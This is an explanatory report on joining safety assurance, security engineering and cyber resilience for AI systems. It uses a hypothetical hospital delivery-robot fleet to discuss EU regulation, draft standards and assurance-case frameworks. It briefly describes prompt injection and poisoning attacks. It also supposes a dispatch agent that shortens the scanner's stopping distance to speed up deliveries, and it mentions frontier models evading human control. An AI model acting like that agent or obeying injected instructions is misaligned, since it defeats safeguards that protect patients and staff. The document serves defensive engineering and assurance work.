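# Joining safety assurance, security engineering and cyber resilience for AI systems

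## What safety assurance, security engineering and cyber resilience each do

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to show that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Security engineering means designing, building and testing a system to resist deliberate attack. Cyber resilience is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks while essential functions continue. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s. He adds that the two disciplines remain poorly integrated, although engineers have long known that a security weakness can affect safety.

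A hypothetical hospital illustrates the differences. It runs 200 delivery robots that carry medicines, meals and linen between wards. Each works 2,000 hours a year, or 400,000 across the fleet. A camera on each robot feeds a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled images to recognise people. A separate laser scanner stops the robot when anything comes too close. The manufacturer sends new versions of the detector over the network.

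### The three disciplines at work

Safety assurance begins with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, whatever their cause. For example, a robot is in a hazardous state if it is moving at full speed towards a patient its detector has missed, whether glare, a scratched lens or a saboteur caused the miss.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which adapts its terms from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, treats risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting, even though some harm remains possible. Suppose the hospital tolerates one injury from a collision in ten years across the whole fleet. The fleet runs for 4 million robot-hours in that time, so the tolerable rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per robot-hour. Confirming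 a rate that low by observation alone would take too long to be useful. Even with no injuries, the fleet would have to run for about 12 million robot-hours, or 30 years, before the record ruled out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

So besides testing a system, engineers argue that it is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. In the robots' safety case, engineers might claim that the fleet stays below the tolerable rate in these corridors and at these speeds, and support the claim with braking tests, failure data for the scanner and measurements of how often the detector misses people.

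*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets out how engineers of a critical system, such as an autopilot, build a case like this. The engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, and look for hazards, which are circumstances in which the two together could cause harm. They write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets the requirements, and assemble the case. The paper reports that in modern aircraft, requirements that did not deal with a hazard have led to accidents, but failures of verification have not. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the safety work had not dealt with a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

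Security engineers start from threats, which are deliberate actions an adversary might take against the system. For example, someone with a stolen maintenance password might replace the person detector with a doctored version. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks the problem into an asset worth attacking, an adversary who wants to attack it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. In this example, the asset is the detector and the vulnerability is the password. Defences such as access control, strong authentication and input checks protect the asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

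Cyber resilience takes over when those defences fail. When the hospital learns that someone has broken into the update server, the robots drop to walking pace and rely on the laser scanner alone. This is a degraded mode, a reduced way of operating that keeps the system safe when part of it cannot be relied on. Medicines still reach the wards while staff restore the last version of the detector that they trust. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) separates resilience to the threats and events that a design allows for from resilience to those it does not, including threats that the designers dismissed as incredible or never thought of. Engineers often achieve the first kind, but the paper considers the second much harder.

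### Why the disciplines grew apart

Past data can show how often accidents happen, but not how often to expect an attack that nobody has yet tried. The National Academies put the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, which means that someone who flew every day could expect about 25,000 years to pass before a fatal accident. The figure is informative because aircraft are rarely brought down on purpose. In the robot fleet, a random fault that occurs once in a million hours would affect one machine about every two and a half years. A tampered update can reach all 200 robots overnight, and the attacker can time the attack for the hour when the corridors are fullest.

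The tools differ for the same reason. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that may arrive corrupted. To detect random noise, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. An intelligent adversary can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to stop her. Likewise, a checksum on the robots' updates would catch errors from a bad connection but would not protect against the stolen password.

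Safety and security evidence also go out of date at different rates. A braking test stays valid until someone changes the brakes, the floor or the load. A penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, can become outdated the day somebody publishes a new attack, even if the robot has not changed. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, and that this may shorten the working life of installed equipment. That makes planning harder for safety engineers used to machinery that lasts for decades.

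Safety and security also differ over disclosure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical-systems engineering has evolved through open discussion. An operator who publishes the details of a near miss helps other operators, but the same details can help an attacker. The 2013 paper calls for a new claim in the safety case, that the system leaks no information that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack, and notes that even project-management records and details of the software tools could help an attacker. The difference is more one of habit than of principle, since security researchers also publish vulnerabilities, usually once a fix exists.

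For a long time the separation was tolerable because engineers assumed that an "air gap", the absence of any connection to outside networks, kept attackers away from safety equipment. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud call the gap "often a myth", because safety systems now run on commodity hardware and communicate over standard networks.

### If it is not secure, is it safe?

Their paper's subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe", became the slogan of security-informed safety, the practice of including attacks in the safety argument. The reasoning behind it is that considering attackers leaves the hazards the same but changes the judgement of how likely each one is to end in an accident, because the analyst can no longer assume that nobody intends harm.

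The paper illustrates this with an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top-level claim is that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably. That claim splits into one about the present and one about the future. The argument about the present traces the deployed device back through configuration, staff training and the supply chain to a device that was evaluated. An attacker can compromise any of these links. The case assumes that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one, but a compromised supplier can make that false. It also relies on software tools, and a tampered tool can insert malicious code or suppress its own findings. A significant portion of the safety case therefore has to address security explicitly.

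The hospital faces the same difficulty. Its test results cover one version of the detector, but its safety claim concerns whatever model the robots are currently running. If an intruder can swap the model, the results may describe a different system. The robots might still be safe, but nobody could show it. *Security-informed safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security.

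The slogan does not always hold. According to Hampton's *SSS'25 Event Report* (2025), McDermid told the 2025 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium that it is "not true in general", though the two properties are strongly related. For example, a thief who copies the robots' delivery records has breached security without injuring anyone. If the laser scanner acts directly on the brakes and has no network connection, the claim about collisions may still hold when an intruder controls everything else. The 2013 paper allows for such cases by dividing the issues in any "safe and secure" claim into those that concern security only, safety only, and both. The slogan holds where an attacker can reach something the safety argument depends on.

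Security analysis checks whether an attacker could put a system into a dangerous state. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher examined a research vehicle with learned object detection and laser sensors. False data sent to the component that sets the target speed could make the vehicle drive into obstacles that the laser had already detected. False data could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is itself dangerous. Stopping can also be unsafe for a robot in a hospital, for example if it blocks the doors of an operating theatre.

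A secure system can still be unsafe. The 737 MAX crashes did not involve an attack. Lin and colleagues describe a medical AI that resists data breaches but harms patients through biases it has learned. Harm can also occur without a fault. The National Academies describe systems that work as intended but encounter a situation beyond their abilities. Even if the robots' detector is perfectly protected from attack, it will miss children if its training images contained none.

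These are arguments for a joint assurance case, which is one argument, or several linked ones, covering accidents, attacks and recovery for the same system. Co-assurance is the wider activity of co-ordinating safety and security assurance. There is more agreement that a joint case is needed than on how to build one. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, wrote *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because it found little guidance on how to structure such an argument.

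### What AI adds

Engineers verify a conventional system largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The robots' detector learned to tell a person from a coat stand, so there is no written rule for engineers to inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby propose an architectural remedy, in which engineers add a second component to compensate for one they can assure only weakly. Here, the laser scanner compensates for the detector. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build into products, are harder still to assure. Their developers, unlike the hospital, do not know the environment in which the system will operate, so they cannot complete even the early steps of the analysis.

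Learning also gives attackers new ways to compromise a system. They can poison the training data, planting a fault that no review of the program code will reveal. They can also alter the model's inputs. McDermid showed the symposium how people had tried to fool an autonomous driving system by putting labels on stop signs. Royal Society (2026) describes altered images that look unchanged to people but that an AI misclassifies, and all AI classifiers seem susceptible to this. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. If the hospital used such a model for dispatching, a line typed into a delivery note could redirect a trolley of controlled drugs.

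Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against adversarial inputs may lower accuracy on ordinary ones, and that fixing one weakness may create another. Every update to a learned detector also calls the earlier safety evidence into question, so safety evidence starts to go out of date much as security evidence does.

AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, don't fit neatly into the old division between safety and security. Suppose a dispatch agent told to cut delivery times finds that robots move faster when the scanner's stopping distance is shorter, and changes the setting. There is no intruder and no broken part, yet the agent has defeated a protection just as an intruder would. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives under safety because the harm is unintended. That seems right for assigning blame, but a random failure rate is a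 poor model of something that searches for a way round a control, and the hospital would do well to borrow the security team's methods. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety (2025)* makes a related distinction between "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular context of use, and "upstream" safety, which concerns what a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) might do in any context, including evading human control.

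### Rival definitions of AI safety and AI security

People who work on AI do not agree on what "safety" and "security" cover. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts broadly agree that AI security protects models from external threats, while AI safety means anything from reliable functioning to preventing deepfakes and bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, defines safety broadly. Lin and colleagues quote it as including the prevention of AI "being used for nefarious purposes". The main definitions differ on how to classify an event in which radio noise garbles an update to the robots and no attacker is involved.

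| Source | Safety | Security | The garbled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Harm that the system does to its environment | Harm that the environment does to the system | Security, and safety too if a robot then hits someone |
| Lin and colleagues | Avoiding unintended harmful outcomes | Resilience to intentional attacks | Safety |
| Royal Society | Meeting functional requirements so as to operate reliably | Withstanding malicious or inadvertent perturbations | Security |

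Intent is the more useful dividing line for a joint assurance case, because it determines whether the analyst can reason from failure rates or must reason about an opponent. Direction, the test Bloomfield and Rushby use, is better for tracing how an attack on the system leads to harm to people, but it depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, which is hard to decide for the dispatch agent and its scanner.

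Researchers also disagree about which harms safety should cover. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* contrasts two conceptions of the field. The broad one includes any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, including misinformation, privacy and economic harm. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and so excludes projects that do not use engineering methods, whatever harm they prevent. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether safety engineers can realistically stretch their methods to such intangible harms. A hospital can avoid some of this disagreement by stating in its case which harms it means.

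In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, and notes that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security does practical harm. He proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, which has overtones of guarding and protection, for security, without renaming existing laws and standards. His example is an automated vehicle whose safety case claims a mitigation for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install one that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception. This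 security threat is a defeater for a safety claim, meaning a specific reason why a claim in an assurance case might be false or its evidence insufficient. Zhao argues that if the review papers use *anquan* for both matters, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never ask for evidence that the signature check works.

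## What standards and laws require to be shown

European Union law increasingly determines whether a manufacturer must prove that a signature check works. Three regulations are relevant to a product like the hospital's robots. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most connected hardware and software. The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines.

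None of the three laws requires an assurance case by name, but they require proof of compliance in other forms. The AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires technical documentation that lets national authorities and notified bodies assess whether the system complies. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments designate to check products. A manufacturer can organise this material in a joint assurance case, but has to check the case against each law separately because each law covers a different part of the argument.

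### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. It sets no thresholds, but the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Without them, a manufacturer must argue that its own figures are good enough.

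The accuracy duty is the simplest. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. For the robots' person detector, one metric might be the share of people it misses at a given distance and light level.

Robustness means that the system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise within the system, in its environment or from its interactions with people and other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

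Cybersecurity means resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to change the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

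The AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity mainly by intent, much as Lin and colleagues separate safety from security. If the detector misses a patient because of glare, the manufacturer has a robustness problem, whereas a miss caused by a printed pattern that somebody stuck on the wall is a cybersecurity problem. The dispatch agent that changes the scanner's settings is harder to classify, but it seems to belong under robustness because no third party is involved.

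Article 15 doesn't list cyber resilience separately. It puts fail-safe plans under robustness and responses to attacks under cybersecurity. The robots' walking-pace mode could support claims about both robustness and cybersecurity, but only if engineers test it for both. A test in which the camera fails at random shows that the scanner takes over from a broken camera, but not that it takes over when an intruder controls the robot's software.

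### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

A manufacturer can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting three conditions in Article 12 of the CRA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024). The product must meet the CRA's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet a second set of requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendments add the same rule to the AI Act.

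Under the third condition, a manufacturer cannot rely on ordinary IT security alone. An accompanying recital says the risk assessment should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A robot maker that had encrypted its network traffic but never tried to fool the detector would struggle to make the declaration truthfully.

Article 12 does not change the accuracy and robustness duties. A joint assurance case for a system under Article 15 therefore needs a separate claim for each of the three properties, since the CRA declaration can support only the cybersecurity claim. The evidence is harder to separate, because if engineers retrain the detector to resist printed patterns, the security evidence improves but the declared accuracy figures may no longer hold. If two teams keep separate files, one can easily go out of date without anybody noticing.

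The declaration is also weaker evidence than it looks. It settles the legal question of whether an authority should treat the cybersecurity duty as met, but the safety argument must show how likely a tampered update is to reach the robots and what they would do if it did. That requires the test results behind the declaration.

The rules on who checks the product make joint review easier. The AI Act's assessment procedure generally covers both its own requirements and the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). A notified body competent under the AI Act can also check the CRA's requirements once it has shown it has the expertise. However, for certain products that the CRA classes as important or critical, the security requirements go through the CRA's own procedures if the AI Act would let manufacturers assess the products themselves.

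### When the duties apply

The amendments to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as cameras that identify people by their faces from a distance. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

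The CRA's timetable has not changed. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. If an attacker broke into the robots' update server, the manufacturer would have to report it before anyone had finished working out whether the robots were still safe.

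A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The CRA similarly applies its full requirements to older products once they are substantially modified.

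This matters for learned components because manufacturers retrain them. Neither rule makes clear whether a new version of a detector is a significant change. In March 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on the CRA that addresses the difference between maintenance and substantial modification. Until this is settled, manufacturers have some reason not to update an old model, even though new attacks keep appearing.

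### The draft cybersecurity standards

The legal requirements are broad, and manufacturers look for the detail in harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission had not cited any standard for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) by 30 July 2026, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, a private guide.

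CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), draft standard prEN 18282, is meant to detail the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, sent it to their members for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and expect to publish it on 12 January 2027.

Under the draft, a provider describes the system's setting and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The measures closely follow the wording of Article 15. They cover five problems, with steps to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. Against poisoned training images, the robots' manufacturer might restrict who can add images, screen new ones, halt updates when it finds a bad batch, retrain from a clean set, and limit the speed of any robot running a suspect model, which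 is both a safety and a security measure.

The introduction to prEN 18282 states that attacks can harm health and safety, but the draft leaves overall risk management and conventional IT security to other standards. It also contains two definitions of risk. The AI Act definition combines the probability and severity of harm. The cybersecurity definition combines the probability of an incident with the loss or disruption it causes, which a note describes as harm to an organisation. The same events can rank differently under the two definitions. An attack that stops all 200 robots for a day causes great disruption and perhaps no injuries. A printed pattern that hides one patient from one robot causes little disruption but could kill someone. The people who write a joint case will have to decide how to put both on one scale.

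The other draft, prEN 40000-1-2, supports the CRA and covers every kind of product with digital elements. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) sets out principles such as security by design and a cycle of assessing, treating, communicating and reviewing risks. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for accepting risks, taking account of the state of the art, applicable standards and the product's expected use. Safety engineers would find that permissive because they work to a level of risk that society tolerates. The draft does have manufacturers consider the user's health and safety when they describe the product's intended use, but the patient in the corridor is not the robots' user.

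This standard, prEN 40000-1-2, is further along but will carry less legal weight. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, last updated on 16 November 2026, reports that it passed its formal approval in early October, with ratification due on 2 November, and that there are no plans to cite it in the Official Journal. Following it would therefore not earn a presumption of conformity. The Commission is expected to cite a companion standard on handling vulnerabilities, prEN 40000-1-3, which Applus+ Laboratories lists as still awaiting formal approval. In November the Commission gave the standards bodies three more months for several CRA standards but did not change manufacturers' compliance date.

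Manufacturers who don't want to wait can already use EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They apply to deep neural networks, including generative AI, and vendors, integrators and operators can all use them. In an earlier version of the specification, ETSI (2025) divided the principles into 72 items that an organisation could track.

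The life-cycle approach covers stages that a product test would miss, such as disposal. A robot that the hospital sells for scrap may still hold a working copy of the detector that an attacker could practise on. EN 304 223 addresses security risks, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so a manufacturer that followed every principle in it would still need a hazard analysis to know which successful attacks could injure somebody.

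### Functional safety standards for AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have approached the problem through functional safety, which concerns the functions that must work for a machine to stay safe, such as the robots' emergency stop. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risk factors for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The robots are an example of the second, because the laser scanner protects people from them. They would be an example of the first if they depended on the detector to stop for people.

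The technical report describes practice and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is to have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says engineers should use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

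Security is a small part of this work. The published scope of TR 5469 doesn't mention it. The scope of the new guidance, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". That is an improvement, but general considerations will not be enough for the hospital to judge how far to trust the scanner if an attacker can reach its settings.

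Following the security standards and then the safety standards is therefore not enough to produce a joint case. The security standards contain little on how an attack becomes an accident, and the functional safety work contains little on how an attacker might defeat a safety function. EU lawmakers have recognised part of this problem, and the amended AI Act directs the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety legislation together.

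### The code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers safety and security together. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs the code writes a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, then sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

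The model report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, in one argument that covers both safety and security measures. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also needs protection from theft, because a thief can remove the refusals. Of the rules described here, this chapter comes closest to requiring a joint assurance case.

Its legal effect is limited because, according to the European Union, codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, although a developer can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The chapter also concerns risks on a much larger scale than a hospital's. Even with an excellent report on whether a developer's model helps people make biological weapons, the hospital would not know whether a forged delivery note could redirect a trolley of controlled drugs.

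A manufacturer of robots that use an AI model needs information from the model's developer about how the model fails. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But Article 25 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, so the manufacturer would be wise to put the same terms in its contract with the developer.

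### What the robots' manufacturer must show

Until July 2026, the AI Act listed machinery among the products to which Article 15 would apply directly. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a second list of products, to which most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules adopted under powers in the main law). The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, and these added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the result will depend on the delegated acts.

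It is not yet clear whether the CRA route will work for the robots. The rule that lets a CRA declaration satisfy the cybersecurity duty refers to Article 15 of the AI Act, and the amendments to the Machinery Regulation do not repeat that rule. A careful manufacturer would keep the underlying security evidence in a form it can resubmit. In the meantime, machinery manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, which could include prEN 18282 if the Commission cites it.

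The new AI requirements will apply only if the detector counts as high-risk. For this kind of component, that means the robot must need a third-party assessment on health and safety grounds, and the detector must be a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

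The manufacturer might say that the detector is there to plan smoother routes and that the laser scanner keeps people safe. That depends on whether the scanner protects people when the detector fails, which is a claim in the safety case. The claim would be much weaker if an intruder could change the scanner's stopping distance. So the manufacturer needs some joint analysis of safety and security before it can tell which legal duties it has.

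A product's classification under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) affects who checks its compliance. According to DLA Piper's summary, the Commission's draft guidance bases classification on the main function of the whole product. A delivery robot containing a router would be classified as a delivery robot, so it would probably avoid the stricter procedures for routers.

| Duty | Applies from | Evidence for the robots | Recipient | Depends on classification? |
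|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (CRA) | 11 September 2026 | Early warning, full notification, final report | ENISA's reporting platform | No |
| Meet health and safety requirements (Machinery Regulation) | 20 January 2027 | Hazard analysis, braking tests, scanner failure data | Authorities, or a notified body where the law requires one | Only the choice of assessor |
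| Meet security requirements (CRA) | 11 December 2027 | Risk assessment, tests of the update process, plan for handling vulnerabilities | Authorities, or a notified body for some important and critical products | Only the choice of assessor |
| Meet AI requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts) | By 2 August 2028 | Rates of missed people, tests in glare, attacks on the detector, tests of the walking-pace mode | To be settled by the delegated acts; accuracy figures probably also go to the hospital | **Yes: only if the detector is high-risk** |

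## Choosing among the published frameworks

European law sets out what the robots' manufacturer must show, but the manufacturer has to decide how to organise the work. Several groups have published frameworks for this, usually described as "integrated", "unified" or "holistic", but their outputs have little in common. One produces a structured argument, another a confidence rating, and another a list of attacks. The manufacturer could follow some of them fully and still not have a joint assurance case.

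Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Does the framework define one system boundary? An argument about the robots has to take in the update server, the laser scanner and the nurse who pushes a stalled robot out of the way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, warn that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the wrong direction.
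2. Does it analyse accidents and attacks together? Glare and a printed pattern can make the detector miss the same patient.
3. Does it include a way to settle conflicts? A login on the robots' manual release would stop intruders from moving them, but it would also delay a nurse who needs to clear the doors of an operating theatre.
4. Does it produce one argument that a reviewer can follow from the top claim down to the evidence?
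5. Does it set out when engineers must revise that argument?

### York's modular argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) sets out a template for the whole safety case of an AI system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects social, ethical and technical reasoning; the term does not refer here to combining safety and security. A grounded argument relies on established safety practice.

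The template has four linked modules. Habli and colleagues draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks broad claims into narrower ones until each can be supported by evidence. The main claim of the ethics module, at the top, is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. In the hospital, the argument would have to justify why a visitor who gets nothing from the linen deliveries must still share the corridor with the robots.

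In the system module below it, engineers claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. As in other safety cases, they derive safety requirements from hazards and refine them as the design becomes more detailed. Habli and colleagues illustrate this step with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. A missed fire is a hazard, so the service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. It must also produce no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month, because a false alarm could send crews to the wrong place.

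That limit makes sense for random errors, but an attacker needs only one well-timed forged alert to draw the crews away from a real fire, and the service could still be within its monthly limit.

The remaining two modules cover the AI models inside the system. One is for general-purpose models, such as a language model the hospital might use for dispatching. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The other is for models trained for a specific purpose, such as the robots' detector.

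### From a system requirement to a trained detector

The purpose-specific module builds on an earlier York method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes the method's six stages, which engineers carry out alongside model development and repeat when later work casts doubt on earlier results.

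The manufacturer would begin with scoping, in which engineers work out what the detector has to contribute to the safety requirements for the whole robot. Suppose that a robot meets someone in its path ten times an hour, that the laser scanner fails to stop it in one encounter in 100,000, and that someone is hurt whenever the detector and the scanner both fail. The detector can then miss no more than one person in 400, because 10 × 1/400 × 1/100,000 comes to the tolerable rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per robot-hour.

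Next, the engineers turn this figure into testable requirements, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance and another in glare. In the data stage, they show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, for example that they include enough wheelchair users. They then justify how they trained the model, verify it against the requirements, and check that it still meets them when it runs on a robot. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 separate items of safety evidence.

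Habli and colleagues report what the model-training stage achieved in one medical example. A reinforcement-learning model, trained to choose the actions that bring the best results, recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. Across 2,160 cases, the model recommended a large change in 35%, while clinicians had made one in 3%. The engineers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a training penalty proportional to the amount by which a change exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases.

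This is a good example of tracing a clinical hazard to one term in a training formula. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a comparison on existing cases cannot show whether patients would do better.

AMLAS is weaker against attackers. The calculation for the detector assumes that the detector and the scanner fail independently. An intruder who controls the update server might replace the detector and shorten the scanner's stopping distance on the same night. This would be a common cause, a single event that defeats several protections. Even if the intruder disabled only the scanner, a detector that exactly met its requirement would miss someone every 40 robot-hours, which on the same assumptions is 100,000 times the tolerable injury rate.

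York's methods cover some attacks. Habli and colleagues list trusted data sources, protection of data in transit and adversarial examples among the ways to assure training data. They also describe robustness tests that degrade images with haze, low contrast and blur. The best-performing model changed as the haze got thicker, so a manufacturer that compared detectors only on clear images might choose the wrong one. These tests would help with glare, but less with a printed pattern, because an attacker can try many patterns and use whichever works.

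*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A requirement that nobody can replace the model without permission would have to come from another source. AMLAS is also designed for models trained offline on labelled examples. The sepsis model shows that engineers can adapt it to other kinds of learning, but a dispatch agent that chooses its own steps would require more adaptation.

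The BIG argument covers conflicts in more detail than the other frameworks. Developers have to justify trade-offs between benefits, harms and people's autonomy, and show that no group bears the risks without sharing the benefits. To do this, Habli and colleagues suggest reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent. The hospital could use it to discuss the login on the manual release, but the template doesn't give a security team an obvious place to raise the problem.

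Habli and colleagues expect developers to update the safety case as evidence and circumstances change, but leave open which events should trigger a revision. Their examples include a robot that helps people dress, a drone, the satellite and intensive care, but none covers all four modules. They call for case studies on actual AI systems and for closer integration of safety and security, "possibly under the broader umbrella of resilience engineering". A manufacturer using the template today therefore has to integrate the two itself.

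A hazard-based argument also depends on the engineers having thought of the right requirements. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose extensions to conventional safety assurance to help with this. They recommend causal models, which show how conditions in the environment and the system cause one another. For the robots, one chain might run from low sun to glare on a polished floor, then to a washed-out image, an undetected patient and a robot that fails to slow down. Engineers could check that they have a requirement for each link and a test for each important combination of conditions.

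Burton and colleagues write about safety, but an analyst could add an attacker to the same model. Someone with the maintenance password could change the camera's exposure and produce the same washed-out image as bright sun. The model would show where the paths from the two causes join.

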